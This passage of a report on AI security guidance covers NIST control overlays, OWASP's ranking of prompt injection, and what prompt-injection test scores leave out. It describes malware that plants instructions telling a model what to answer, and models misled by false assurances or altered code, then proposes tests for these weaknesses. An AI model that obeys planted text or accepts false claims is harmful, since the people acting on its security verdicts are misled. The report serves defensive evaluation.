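The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is further from specific advice. It plans a series of overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, lists overlays for language models, single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. The overlay text it offers for download is an annotated outline for predictive AI. (The title follows an executive order that tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

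David C notes that OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection first among attacks on language model applications. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends OWASP's work for planning defences, but cautions that the 2025 list focuses on language models and may not fully cover attacks specific to agents.

### What a prompt-injection score covers

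Much of this advice concerns planted instructions, but a model that followed none of them could still be misled by a false assurance or an altered function. Unit 42's *Auditing the Gatekeepers* reports similar weaknesses beyond code, in models that judge whether text complies with a policy.

This limits what a buyer can conclude from a system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model. A prompt-injection test normally counts a failure when the model follows a planted instruction. A low failure rate therefore suggests that the model will resist malware like Skynet, which included an instruction telling the model what to answer. It doesn't show whether false assurances or familiar functions would mislead the model, unless the developer tested those too.

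A test of false evidence would give the model pairs of vulnerable and patched code, showing each pair with a true claim about the relevant check, with a false claim, and with no claim. It would report the detection rate and false positive rate for each version. A test of familiar forms would compare the model's results on original and altered functions, using new patterns that the model could not have seen in training. Both tests should also report how often the model gave no usable verdict.

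Even then, the result would apply mainly to conditions like those tested. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that current security evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly reflect real use. A company that plans to act on verdicts automatically would need to repeat the tests in its own pipeline, with its own instructions and metadata written by its contributors.
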